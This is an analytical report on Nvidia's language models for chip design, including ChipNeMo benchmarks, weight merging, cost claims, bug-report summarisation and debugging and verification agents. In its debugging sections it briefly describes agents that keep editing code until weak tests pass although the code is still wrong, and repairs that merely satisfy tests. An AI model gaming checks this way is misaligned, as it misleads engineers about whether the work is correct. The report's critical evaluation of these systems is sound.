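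| Model | Python: easy | Python: medium | Python: hard | Tcl: easy | Tcl: medium | Tcl: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0% | 0% | 0.1 | 7% | 4% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | 20% | 52% | 1.1 |
| ChipNeMo 70B, public examples only | 19% | 11% | 1.4 | 29% | 52% | 2.4 |
| ChipNeMo 70B, with Nvidia's examples | 49% | 32% | 3.6 | 45% | 56% | 2.9 |
| The same, with retrieval | 77% | 36% | 2.3 | 84% | 85% | 0.8 |

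GPT-4's scores of zero on the Python tool are almost no evidence of how well it can program, because the library is private and GPT-4 had no way to know the names of its functions. An expert programmer would also have scored zero without the manual. The 2023 version included a fairer test, in which the team added explanations of the relevant functions to the prompt for each hard task. In that test, Llama 2 70B did better than most of the models on the Python tool but still did badly in Tcl, perhaps because its training data contained little Tcl.

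Here the experts' examples helped a great deal, raising the pass rate on easy Python tasks from 19% to 49%. Retrieval also helped with short scripts, where the main difficulty is finding the right command, but it lowered scores on hard scripts in both languages. Liu and colleagues think current retrieval methods work less well for code than for prose.

The 2023 version lists only 10 hard tasks for each tool, along with 150 easy and 30 medium tasks for the Python tool. With 10 tasks, one script that goes from useless to perfect raises the average by a point, so the differences among scores from 2.3 to 3.6 could easily be luck. It's clearer that no model could do the hard tasks well. ChipNeMo's best average was 3.6 out of 10, which suggests that engineers would have had to rewrite much of a typical script.

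None of these tests measured time saved, and the ratings can't substitute for that measurement. A good answer might save a junior engineer half a day of waiting for a colleague in another time zone, while a wrong command could waste an afternoon. The potential savings are large, since designers spent up to 60% of their time on debugging and checklist tasks, according to internal studies that Liu and colleagues cite. In October 2023 IEEE Spectrum reported that Nvidia couldn't yet claim a 5% gain in productivity, and that ChipNeMo wasn't ready for the long, large trial needed to show one.

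### Merging two models to restore instruction-following

ChipNeMo often failed to follow instructions in Nvidia's prompts, such as to use only the supplied passages or to say when those passages didn't contain the answer. In *ChipAlign*, Deng, Bai and Ren (2024) tested it on IFEval, a public set of 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as listing exactly ten names. By the strictest measure, ChipNeMo 70B followed all the instructions in 27.9% of the prompts, compared with 43.2% for Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B.

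They explain that training on specialised text changes the weights a lot, which overwrites habits learned in alignment. Their experiments support this. Training a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on questions about OpenROAD, a free chip-layout tool, lowered its IFEval score from 67.5% to 60.0%. ChipNeMo differs slightly because it started from the unaligned Llama 2, which lacked Meta's chat training. Its weakness probably comes at least partly from the smaller public collection of conversations that Nvidia used instead.

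More alignment data would help in either case, but Meta hadn't released its own. Deng and colleagues instead combined the weights of ChipNeMo and Meta's chat model, with no further training. This is possible because both models are versions of Llama 2 70B, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

Their method treats each table of weights as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the table has numbers. It first divides each table by its length (the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries), so that both arrows have length 1. Call the results A for ChipNeMo and B for the chat model. The method then finds the angle Θ between them and takes a point M on the arc that joins them:

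```
Θ = arccos(A · B)
M = [sin(λΘ) / sin(Θ)] A + [sin((1 − λ)Θ) / sin(Θ)] B
```

A · B means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The number λ sets the mixture, with 1 giving only ChipNeMo and 0 only the chat model. Finally, the method multiplies M by a^λ × b^(1−λ), where a and b are the original lengths, to restore its scale.

Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and λ is 0.6. The angle between A and B is 90 degrees, and the formula gives M = (0.81, 0.59), which has length 1. An ordinary weighted average would give (0.6, 0.4), which has length 0.72. But two models built from the same Llama 2 model probably have weights that point in nearly the same direction, and for small angles the formula gives almost the same result as a weighted average. Using the formula instead of an average may therefore matter less than the choice of λ.

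Deng and colleagues used 0.6, which had worked best on their OpenROAD test. Merging the two 70-billion-parameter models took 43 minutes on an ordinary processor. These were the results:

| Test | Llama 2 70B Chat | ChipNeMo 70B | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strictest measure | 43.2% | 27.9% | 54.3% |
| Nvidia questions, asked singly | 57.00 | 66.75 | 74.25 |
| Nvidia questions, with follow-ups | 30.25 | 54.50 | 62.75 |

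The merged model followed instructions better than either of the two models it combined. Deng and colleagues suggest that those two had learned complementary things from different alignment data. The merged model did about as well as ChipNeMo on multiple-choice questions about chips, so it seems to have lost little knowledge in the merger.

The evidence is weaker for the Nvidia questions. Hardware engineers supplied 39 of them, and GPT-4 graded each answer 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 by comparing it with a correct one. A 7.5-point gain is equivalent to about twelve answers moving up one grade. Still, one example shows why the repair matters. An engineer asked how to build one part of a project, and the prompt included an instruction to rely on the supplied passages. Meta's model and ChipNeMo each gave a command that the passages didn't support, while the merged model gave the right one.

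### Whether adaptation saved money

Nvidia also argued that adapted models were cheaper. *Assessing Economic Viability* (Sharma, Ene and colleagues, 2024) compared ChipNeMo 70B with two leading general models of early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Engineers rated the scripts each model wrote for a timing tool on more than 50 tasks. ChipNeMo scored 79% for accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo 70% and Claude 68%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest hallucination rate, at 2%, and Claude's was 11%.

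The cost estimate assumes 175 engineers who each ask 15 to 50 questions a day for 120 days. At the heaviest use, this is about a billion tokens. Sharma and colleagues put the price per million tokens at $1 for ChipNeMo, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $40 for Claude. ChipNeMo would cost $1,208 in total, over 95% less than GPT-4 Turbo at $30,000 or Claude at $40,000.

But the $1,208 includes only $208 for training. Sharma and colleagues counted just the 120 million tokens of training text that concerned this tool, or 0.5% of the total. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, the full 20,500 GPU-hours would cost $41,000, which is more than Claude's entire bill. Some of that cost could fairly be assigned to ChipNeMo's other uses, but nobody could have trained the model they tested for $208. The figure also leaves out the time of the experts who wrote examples.

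The savings are also tiny for a company like Nvidia. Even by Sharma and colleagues' figures, choosing ChipNeMo over Claude saves at most about $220 per engineer over six months. An engineer's time costs far more, so accuracy should have decided the choice. ChipNeMo's nine-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo was worth having, but the next general model could erase a lead like that.

Secrecy was a better argument for a custom model at the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a custom model avoids sending confidential designs to another company, but Nvidia could also avoid this by running an unadapted open model on its own computers. Dally told IEEE Spectrum that Nvidia had 30 years of design documents and code to learn from, which the makers of design software lacked. That advantage is real, though retrieval can use the same documents without any training.

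### What came after ChipNeMo

Nvidia continued to train specialised models, but increasingly to write circuit code. In August 2024, an Nvidia director said its researchers had developed a language model to speed up writing Verilog and that the company would use it for future products, according to Flaherty in *LLMs, autonomous AI agents speed up Nvidia chip design*. By then, Mark Ren, who led the ChipNeMo research, was also giving talks on agents.

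Nvidia researchers later combined a specialised model with a general one. In *ACE-RTL*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million examples of writing, changing and debugging RTL, built from public code. This model writes the code, a simulator tests it, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reads the error messages and suggests what to fix. The researchers chose a general model to review the errors because specialised ones tend to be worse at planning, handling long texts and following instructions, much the same weakness that ChipAlign was meant to fix.

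They tested the system on 262 problems from CVDP, a public benchmark of RTL tasks. Working alone, the specialised model solved 65% of the problems that involved changing existing code, while GPT-5 solved 44% and Claude 43%. On the other three kinds of task, it beat the best general model by less than two percentage points. The two models working together solved 81 to 96% of the problems, depending on the kind of task. The loop of testing and fixing therefore mattered much more than the special training. However, the system could find its mistakes unusually easily, because it could run the benchmark's own tests after each attempt.

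By July 2026, the specialised model was no longer necessary for a high score. Nvidia ran the same loop on nine kinds of task, with a single general model in every role. Its own open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, solved 97.1% of the problems, but it was partly adapted because Nvidia had included RTL examples like those from *ACE-RTL* in its training. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, general models from other companies, solved 95.2% and 92.1%.

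*ChipLingo* (2026) argues that general models still need adaptation to handle design tools adequately, because much of the knowledge lies in engineering experience and working habits as well as in manuals. CVDP doesn't show whether adaptation helps with Nvidia's internal questions, since its problems don't depend on private documents. Testing that would mean giving something like the 88 questions to a current general model with good retrieval, and Nvidia doesn't seem to have published such a test.

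There is reason to expect the general model to do much better than GPT-4 did. Llama 2 could take in only 4,096 tokens at once, whereas Nemotron 3 Ultra can take in a million. Nvidia's 67,000 passages come to roughly nine million tokens, so software could now supply about a ninth of the collection with each question, instead of eight passages. The retriever would rarely miss the right passage, and the model would also have the surrounding pages that explain what a "support DL" is. An adapted model would still do better only where the answer depends on knowledge scattered across many documents, or on things that nobody wrote down clearly.

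It isn't clear what Nvidia's engineers use for such questions today. In the GTC remarks that Tom's Hardware quotes, Dally spoke of ChipNeMo and BugNeMo in the past tense ("We had a series of LLMs"). Nvidia might have replaced them, or he might just have been describing how they began. Nvidia still says on its *Design Automation Research Group* page, "We train custom LLMs for chip design". Ren has left to found Agentrys, a start-up that builds agents for chip design. Axios (2026) reported in August that Agentrys had raised $24.5 million.

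## Tests of AI on bug reports and debugging

Nvidia also tested ChipNeMo on bug reports, where it lost to GPT-4. The models had to summarise each report and suggest who should act on it. They didn't have to find the cause of a bug or repair the design, which Nvidia's researchers have since tried with agents. These are four separate jobs, and a tool can be good at one of them and useless at another:

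| Job | What it means for the faulty adder | Nvidia's use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Reducing pages of logs and comments to a paragraph | Reported as in use |
| Assigning | Sending the report to the adder's designer, not the memory team | Reported as in use |
| Finding the cause | Tracing the wrong sum to the leftover carry | Published research, and one vague statement about use |
| Repairing | Restoring the original line of code | Published research |

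In 2024, Flaherty vaguely listed debugging among the tasks Nvidia's language models can help engineers with. The claims that AI summarises and assigns bug reports come from Computer Weekly's paraphrase of Dally.

Zheng and colleagues warn that a tool that succeeds at one stage of debugging may fail at the next. It could correctly point to the adder's carry register but give the wrong reason for the fault. It could also fix the sums by making the adder wait a cycle after each addition, which would halve its speed. A test that checked only the sums would pass this repair.

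### The 30-bug test

Liu and colleagues set aside 30 bugs that they considered "ideal candidates for summarization", mostly because their long comment histories made them hard for a person to summarise quickly. For each bug, the models wrote a technical summary and a managerial one, then recommended someone to take on the task. People rated the results on a seven-point scale. In the table, SteerLM aligned both versions of ChipNeMo:

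| Model | Technical summary | Managerial summary | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, report split into chunks | 6.30 | 6.25 | 6.00 |
| GPT-4, whole report at once | 6.14 | 6.45 | 5.78 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.35 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| ChipNeMo 70B, public examples only | 5.00 | 5.35 | 5.45 |
| ChipNeMo 70B, with Nvidia's examples | 5.05 | 5.25 | 4.27 |

The team had expected ChipNeMo to do well, since its training text included many bug reports. They explain the result by saying that summarising needs little specialised knowledge. This makes sense, because most of what a model needs for a summary is in the report itself, whereas the answer to a chatbot question may depend on facts in another document. GPT-4 was better at general reading and writing than any version of Llama 2, and summarising required little else.

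The explanation fits assignment less well, because choosing the right engineer seems to require the inside knowledge that ChipNeMo had and GPT-4 lacked. However, the paper's one worked example suggests that the task was easier than this. User A writes that the request is unclear and asks User B to list what is needed, and the model assigns the task to User B, which only requires identifying who was asked to reply. Routing a new report with no comments is much harder, because it requires working out which part of the chip is at fault and who is responsible for it.

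Liu and colleagues write that ChipNeMo improved on the Llama 2 chat model, but their main version scored lower than that model on assignment, at 4.27 against 5.00. A version trained without Nvidia's 648 expert examples of bug tasks scored 5.45, and so did a version trained on them with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the examples were fine and that SteerLM's labels were the problem, as with the chatbot.

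Chance is another possible explanation, because the averages seem to come from fewer than 30 ratings each. Thirty whole-number ratings can't average 6.25. Apart from the row for GPT-4 with whole reports, every summary score is a multiple of 0.05, as an average of 20 ratings would be, and every assignment score is a multiple of 1/11 (4.27 is 47/11, rounded), as an average of 11 would be. If there were only 11 ratings, the assignment gap between ChipNeMo and Llama 2 would be eight points in total, which two or three harsh ratings could explain. GPT-4's lead is more secure because it appears in all three columns.

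The assignment ratings measure only whether a recommendation looked sensible. Nvidia's bug database tracks each bug until someone resolves it, so the team could instead have compared each recommendation with the person who fixed the bug.

### Dally's early hopes for summaries

In October 2023 Dally told IEEE Spectrum that bug reports were probably where Nvidia would see "the most productivity gain earliest". When a test fails, he said, the report can include many pages of data. A designer then receives an "ARB" ("action required by") and has to fix the bug. ChipNeMo could summarize the report in as little as one paragraph, with one version for the engineer and another for the manager.

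Dally was therefore most optimistic about the one application in which ChipNeMo scored lower than GPT-4. His optimism doesn't conflict with that result, since he was talking about how much time summaries save, and the test compared how well the models wrote them. A manager with 50 reports to review might find summaries rated 5 out of 7 useful. GPT-4's scores support his view that language models could do the job, but they weaken the case for training a special model, unless Nvidia was unwilling to send its bug reports to another company.

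Engineering managers probably gain the most from bug summaries. According to Liu and colleagues, they spend a lot of time reading the bug database to follow the state of a project. A summary may be all they need to decide what to do next. The designer fixing the bug still needs the failing test, the log and the signals, so a summary saves them only the first few minutes.

### How a summary can lose the decisive detail

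ChipNeMo could take in only 4,096 tokens at once, and many bug reports were longer, so Nvidia's engineers first replaced long file paths with short aliases. They then used hierarchical summarisation, in which the model summarises a report in pieces, then summarises the summaries.

Suppose the report on the faulty adder is 30,000 tokens long. Software splits it into ten chunks of 3,000 tokens, and the model writes a 200-token summary of each. The ten summaries total 2,000 tokens, which is short enough for the model to process at once, so it combines them into a final summary of 150 tokens, 1/200 of the original length. If the ten summaries were still too long, the software would split them into chunks and the model would summarize those again.

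The decisive detail in this report is that the address was wrong by 4,294,967,296, which the adder's designer recognised as 2³². Suppose this number appears once, in the fourth chunk, among hundreds of lines of log. The model could reasonably summarise that chunk as "several tests read wrong data from memory", which omits the number. It can't recover the number when it writes the final summary, because it doesn't see the original chunk again. Even if each of the two steps kept such a detail 90% of the time, it would reach the final summary only 81% of the time.

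Some details matter only in combination. For example, the second chunk might show that the failing tests perform additions in consecutive cycles, and the ninth that all the passing tests leave a gap between additions. An engineer who read both would suspect that something left over from the previous addition was causing the failures. A model that processes one chunk at a time could discard both details, because neither chunk alone shows that they matter.

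Liu and colleagues tested whether chunking did any harm by giving each report whole to a version of GPT-4 that could take in 32,000 tokens. The ratings of its summaries barely changed, and they concluded that chunking had minimal effect on quality. This is stronger evidence about how the summaries read than about whether they left out details, because a rater could notice an omission only by knowing the bug well or reading the whole report, and the team had chosen reports that are hard to get through.

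A model can also distort a short report when summarizing it. The paper's worked example is a request to measure the power used by part of a chip, with a description of about 90 words. The engineer wrote that if the data could be broken down by module, "that will help". In the technical summary, which is slightly longer than the description, the data "needs to be" broken down this way. An engineer who relied on the summary might do six sets of measurements when one would have been enough.

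Newer models can take in far more text, so chunking matters less, but a debugging tool still has to select which of a large chip's signals to include in the model's input.

### BugNeMo and automatic routing

Nvidia has published no test results for BugNeMo, and Dally doesn't distinguish it from ChipNeMo in his quoted remarks at GTC. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that both started from Llama 2, but it draws on the 2023 ChipNeMo paper, so this may not be true of BugNeMo. BugNeMo could be a later version of the model in the 30-bug test, but that is a guess.

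There is just as little evidence on how well the automatic routing works. Nvidia hasn't published how often its software picks the right designer, how often engineers pass a report on to someone else, or how long fixes take with and without the tool. Small differences in accuracy could affect whether the tool saves time. Suppose engineers send 85% of 1,000 reports to the right team, and each mistake wastes half a day. A model that was right 90% of the time would save 25 days of work. At 80%, it would waste 25 days, minus any time it saved on reading the reports.

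Software companies have the same problem, and the methods of measurement there are well established. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) explains that projects such as Mozilla and Google Chromium receive thousands of new reports a month. Researchers train a model on old reports, using the developer assigned to each as the right answer. They often score it by Hit@K, the share of reports for which the right developer is among the model's first K suggestions. If the right developer is among the first three suggestions for 70 of 100 reports, Hit@3 is 70%.

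A model that assigns bug reports would be better trained on who finally fixed each bug than on who first received the report. The adder's bug report, for example, first went to an engineer on the memory team, and a model trained on first assignments would learn to repeat such mistakes. Any database that tracks bugs until they are resolved should show who fixed them.

Some evidence suggests that AI routing can work inside a large company. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) describes COMET, a system at Microsoft that uses language models to assign cloud incidents, and reports that its assignments are accurate. This makes Dally's reported claim more believable, though hardware bugs could still be harder to route because their symptoms can appear far from their causes.

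### Agents that fix compile errors and wrong outputs

Nvidia's researchers have published far more about agents that work on the code itself. The simplest is RTLFixer, which repairs code that doesn't compile, meaning that it breaks the language's rules and can't be simulated. Suppose the adder's code declares `carry` as a plain wire but assigns it a value at each clock tick, which isn't allowed in Verilog. The compiler rejects the line with an error message. RTLFixer searches a collection written by human experts for advice on that kind of error, and might find a note saying to declare such signals as registers. It gives the message and the advice to a language model, which edits the code and compiles it again. This loop continues until no errors remain, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024).

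RTLFixer, using GPT-3.5, by then an old and fairly weak model, got 99% of the programs in a public set of syntax problems to compile, according to *Marco* (Ho, Gong and colleagues, 2025). *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) contrasts it with a simpler method that has no planning step and fewer exchanges with the compiler. The compiler checks syntax reliably but can miss errors in what the code does, so RTLFixer would have nothing to fix in the code with the leftover carry, which compiles.

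Ho, Ren and Khailany (2024) write in *VerilogCoder* that RTLFixer did not raise the share of programs that work correctly. This is a little surprising, since repairing code that doesn't compile should produce at least a few working designs. Their system, VerilogCoder, also tries to fix code that compiles but gives wrong results.

VerilogCoder starts from a written description of a circuit. One group of agents breaks the work into steps and attaches the relevant signals and examples to each. Another writes the code. A debugging agent then runs the code in a simulator with a supplied testbench, which reports how many outputs are wrong and when the first error occurs.

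The agent traces the error with a tool that works backwards from the wrong output. The tool finds the code that sets this output, collects the signals it depends on, and repeats this for as many steps as the agent requests. It returns the relevant code and a table of the signals' values over time, known as a waveform. For the faulty adder, the wrong sum would lead back to `carry`, and the table might look like this (the last column is for the reader, since the tool doesn't know the right values of internal signals):

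| Clock cycle | `start` | `low_sum[32]` | `carry` | Correct `carry` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 1 left over from the first addition is still in `carry` in cycle 3, when the adder uses it for the second sum. A model given these few values alongside the code has a good chance of finding the mistake. Without the tool, it would have to find those values among all the signals in the simulation.

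Ho and colleagues tested VerilogCoder on VerilogEval-Human v2, a public set of 156 tasks in writing code for small circuits from descriptions. VerilogCoder solved 94.2% of them using GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4 Turbo alone. With Llama 3 70B, a weaker open model, VerilogCoder's agents raised the score from 41.7% to 67.3%.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models working alone. They wrote each circuit without running it, whereas VerilogCoder could repeatedly test and edit its code using the same testbench that decided its final score. Some of the gain must come from having more attempts. Real design teams also have tests to run, so this setup isn't unrealistic, but their tests are rarely as complete as a benchmark's. An agent that keeps editing until weaker tests pass could stop at code that is still wrong.

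The 94.2% is also a score for writing small circuits, with debugging as one step. VerilogCoder was correcting mistakes it had just made, and a short text fully described what the code should do. Tracing a bug from its first symptom in the memory system back to the faulty adder would take many more steps, through code that several people wrote.

### Agents that read timing reports

Marco is Nvidia's framework for building such agents. It represents a job as a graph whose nodes are smaller tasks and whose links are the dependencies between them. A developer can assign each task to one or more agents with suitable tools. Two of the agents in *Marco* look for timing problems, which are paths through a circuit that are too slow for the clock, rather than for mistakes in its logic.

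Timing tools report the slack of each path, which is the time left before the next clock tick. A path with negative slack is too slow. Engineers need these reports for many combinations of temperature, voltage and operating mode, and must compare them each time the design changes. *LLM Agents for Chip Design* (Ren, 2024) includes a sample report on two versions of a design, eight days apart. Under one set of conditions, the number of failing endpoints (points where a signal arrives too late) fell from 63 to 49. The paper's LLM agent has to find such changes, explain them and point out the conditions that still cause trouble.

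Ren's sample prompt tells the model "You are not good at math!" and instructs it to use the tools provided for all calculations. This makes sense because ordinary software subtracts numbers without mistakes and the model only has to interpret the results, though it can still get that wrong. The sample analysis on Ren's slides reports that total negative slack improved under all conditions, but in the sample table it got worse under one of the two sets of conditions shown. The analysis may be a placeholder or refer to a longer report, but if the model had written it from that table, an engineer would have to catch the error.

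Experienced engineers scored the correctness of the agent's analyses of six cases from industrial designs. The average score was 8.33 out of 10, and the agent was about 60 times as fast as an experienced engineer. Ho and colleagues omit the details of the cases because the designs are confidential. They report no score for analyses written by people, so it is unclear whether the agent's are better or worse.

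The speed comparison leaves out the time needed to check the analysis. Suppose an engineer needs an hour and the agent a minute. If the engineer then spends 14 minutes checking the agent's work, the job takes 15 minutes, which is four times faster and still very useful. But an average of 8.33 suggests that some analyses had faults, so skipping the check would be risky.

The other timing agent looks for the cause of a problem on particular paths. NVIDIA's *Configurable Graph-Based Task Solving with the Marco Multi-AI Agent Framework* lists its seven test tasks, such as finding missing clock signals and finding pairs of wires whose electrical properties don't match. The agent solved six, while a baseline system without the task graph solved none. This agent's graph is fixed in advance and sets out how to divide up the investigation, so the result is better evidence that a model can follow a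 good procedure than that it can work one out for itself. In the slides, Ren likewise attributes an agent's ability to "the designer's insights and specialized tools".

### Finding bugs in larger designs

Researchers elsewhere have since made progress on finding causes. In *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain 34 bugs that had appeared in synthesis or simulation. OpenAI's o3-mini explained all of them correctly in at least one of five attempts. Most other leading models explained more than 80%, and more than 90% with retrieval. Allowing five attempts makes the task much easier, since a model with a 50% chance of being right on each independent attempt would be right at least once about 97% of the time. An engineer given five different explanations would still have to work out which was right.

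Several newer systems put more effort into collecting evidence before changing any code. In *VeriTrace* (2026), one agent studies the waveform and another makes the repair, partly so that neither has to take in everything at once. The first agent can move backwards and forwards through the waveform, because a bug may begin many cycles before its first visible symptom and in an apparently unrelated part of the circuit. This agent cannot see the testbench, so it has to compare the circuit with the written description, which reduces the risk of a repair that merely satisfies the tests.

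In *RTLDetective*, Javidnia, Zhang and Koushanfar (2026) have an agent experiment on the circuit by predicting what an internal signal should be and testing the prediction in the simulator. With the faulty adder, the agent might force `carry` to 0 in cycle 3 and see whether the second sum comes out right. If the sum is right, the fault is probably in the code that sets `carry`. RTLDetective repaired 86.1% of the bugs in a benchmark called MEIC, compared with 72.2% for the best earlier method, and needed fewer calls to the language model.

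*VeriPilot* (2026) compares the RTL with a reference program that produces the right results, matching the program's variables with signals in the RTL. Ordinary software then traces the dependencies back from the first disagreement, so the language model can't invent a link. This approach could suit Nvidia particularly well because the company already has an executable model of each GPU. But an architect's model may leave out many of the signals in the RTL, which would give the method fewer matches to use.

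The main reason these results may not hold for a GPU is the size of its design. *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* (2026) observes that earlier progress was confined to single modules, whereas bugs in a whole project usually involve several modules and files. Its method reproduces the failure, traces it through the waveform, changes all the affected files and replays the same run to check the repair. The method in *Debug Like a Human* (2026), which is designed for processors, follows an instruction's path through the chip so that the model has to read only the blocks of code along that path.

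Existing tests are small, and better ones would help. According to *VeriBugBench* (2026), a useful test needs the faulty code, the location of the fault and a testbench that triggers it. CirFix, an earlier collection, has 32 such cases. VeriBugBench has more, made by studying how engineers repaired real bugs and applying those changes in reverse to working code. Its bugs are therefore artificial but resemble real ones. Nvidia probably has many more real bugs in its bug database and old versions of its RTL, and could use them to measure how often an agent finds the same cause that Nvidia's engineers found.

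## Benchmarks of AI on design verification

Debugging starts when a check fails, but somebody has to write the check first. Language models have become fairly good at writing single checks. The best agents still rarely complete a whole verification job without leaving a gap, although the benchmark that measures this has a strict pass mark. Models could help with four parts of the work:

- turning a written specification into assertions
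- writing testbenches and stimuli (the inputs that a test feeds to the design)
- raising coverage by writing tests for situations that earlier tests missed
- proposing helper facts, which are intermediate statements that let a proof finish

### Example: granting a request within four cycles

Suppose four units on a chip take turns to use one memory. A counter called `turn` counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again, and unit A can use the memory only when `turn` is 0. Unit A asks by setting `req` to 1. The circuit remembers the request in the register `pending` and grants it by setting `gnt` to 1:

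```
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) begin
    turn <= 0;  pending <= 0;
  end else begin
    turn    <= (turn == 3) ? 0 : turn + 1;
    pending <= req || (pending && !gnt);
  end
assign gnt = pending && (turn == 0);
```

The specification requires the circuit to grant every request within four cycles. This assertion states the same rule:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  req |-> ##[1:4] gnt);
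```

The arrow `|->` means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must follow, and `##[1:4]` means one to four cycles later. The words `disable iff (rst)` switch the check off during a reset.

A formal tool, or prover, can confirm the assertion by covering every case. A request that arrives when `turn` is 0 waits four cycles. One that arrives when `turn` is 1, 2 or 3 waits three, two or one cycles, respectively. No request waits longer than four cycles, so the assertion holds for every sequence of inputs.

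Now suppose the designer adds an input called `busy`, which stops the counter while the memory refreshes its contents. The prover returns a counterexample:

| Clock cycle | `req` | `busy` | `turn` | `gnt` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The grant comes five cycles after the request. Either the circuit is wrong or the specification should have allowed for refreshing, and the prover's result doesn't show which.

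An assertion can also pass without testing anything. If someone has left an assumption in the prover's settings that `req` is always 0, the prover reports the assertion as proven even for the circuit with the `busy` input, because no request ever arrives. Engineers call this a vacuous pass and guard against it by having the prover find at least one run in which `req` is 1. That check doesn't catch an empty assertion like `req && gnt |-> gnt`. Its condition can occur, but it can't fail in any circuit because its conclusion repeats part of its condition.

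Proofs sometimes need helper facts. Suppose the same circuit stores `turn` in an 8-bit register, which can hold any number up to 255. Many provers work by induction. They take any state in which the assertion has held so far and try to show that it can't fail next. The prover might start from a state where `turn` is 100, which the real circuit never reaches, and conclude that a request could wait 156 cycles. The helper fact `turn <= 3` rules out that state. It is easy to prove because `turn` starts at 0 and any value up to 3 leads to another value up to 3.

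### FVEval: translating English into assertions

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FVEval*, tested eight language models on formal verification. Kang was an intern at Nvidia from the University of California, Berkeley, and the others worked at Nvidia. They set three tasks, the last with two types of circuit:

| Task | Problems | Counts as correct if | GPT-4o, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate an expert's description | 79 | Equivalent to the expert's assertion | 45.6% |
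| Translate a description of a randomly generated assertion | 300 | Equivalent to the original assertion | 43.0% |
| Propose an assertion for an arithmetic pipeline, given only its RTL | 96 | The prover can prove it | 10.4% |
| Propose an assertion for a state machine, given only its RTL | 96 | The prover can prove it | 37.3% |

For the translation tasks, Jasper, a commercial formal verification tool from Cadence, checked whether the model's assertion and the reference allowed exactly the same behaviour. This is much better than comparing the wording, since Kang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the similarity of the two texts and correctness.

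Scoring on the last task is much weaker, because any assertion the prover can prove counts as correct. For a state machine with four states, GPT-4o generated the assertion that state 2 always leads to state 0, 1 or 3, which is true and earned full credit. But the circuit's inputs are supposed to determine which of those three states comes next, and a circuit that always went to the wrong one of the three would also pass.

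Newer models do better on the translation tasks. In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier…*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with a small model they had trained. During training, the small model wrote several assertions for each description, and the researchers used a free prover to compare each one with the right answer. They gave equivalent assertions the most weight and wrong ones none.

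| Model | Experts' set, one attempt | Experts' set, any of ten | Random set, one attempt | Random set, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 78.1% | 68.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 92.7% | 81.8% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6% | 90.4% | 81.0% | 94.3% |
| Zou and colleagues' 7B model | 78.8% | 93.4% | 87.0% | 98.8% |

Models can solve nearly all of the random set if they get ten attempts at each problem, but an engineer wouldn't have the reference answer to tell which attempt was right. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so current general models probably score higher.

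GPT-4o's score of 64.1% is 18 points higher than in the original paper, so the set-up must have changed, and only scores from the same paper can safely be compared. The experts' set is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 7B model is wide, running from 69.6% to 87.3%, and includes GPT-5's score.

More seriously, the experts' set hardly tests timing. Zou and colleagues found that 62 of its 79 assertions involve no timing. Only six belong to the same class as the four-cycle grant rule, and the other eleven require something to happen eventually. A model that got every timing assertion wrong could still score 78%. Zou and colleagues suspect that models do have trouble with timing, because they tend to reuse a few familiar "if this, then that" patterns where the description calls for something else.

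### AssertionForge: assertions from a whole specification

FVEval's descriptions are a sentence or two long, but a real specification can fill a hundred pages. Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues (2025), in *AssertionForge*, describe an Nvidia system that reads the whole specification along with the RTL. It builds a knowledge graph, a network of named things and the links between them:

1. A language model reads the specification and extracts its modules, registers and signals and the relations between them.
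2. An ordinary program adds the signals and logic in the RTL, and links the two sources wherever the names match.
3. For each signal that the specification mentions, the system gathers a summary of the design, relevant passages, and random walks through the graph that tend to lead to other important signals.
4. A language model discards the less useful material. GPT-4o then writes a test plan and the assertions.

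In the memory example, a walk from `req` might pass through `pending` and `turn` to `busy`. The passage about requests might never mention refreshing, so a system that searched only for the word `req` could miss information about refreshing.

Bai and colleagues tried this on five public designs, including a small processor and part of an Ethernet controller. They compared it with AssertLLM, an earlier method that uses only the specification, and ran both with GPT-4o. Across the five designs, their results add up as follows:

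| | AssertLLM | AssertionForge |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions written | 1,517 | 4,589 |
| Valid code | 536 (35%) | 2,475 (54%) |
| Proven by Jasper | 168 (11%) | 831 (18%) |

AssertionForge produced about five times as many proven assertions, mainly because it wrote three times as many assertions and a larger share of them were valid code. The proven share of valid assertions hardly changed, at 34% compared with 31%. The graph therefore seems to have helped GPT-4o find more to write about and use the right names, but it helped much less with making the assertions true.

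It's also unclear which parts of AssertionForge matter. On one design, a serial-port controller, it had 27 assertions proven and AssertLLM had 29. Bai and colleagues reran AssertionForge on this design with one component removed at a time. They write that the random walks had a significant effect, but removing them lowered the number of proven assertions only from 27 to 26. Removing the retrieved passages raised it to 38.

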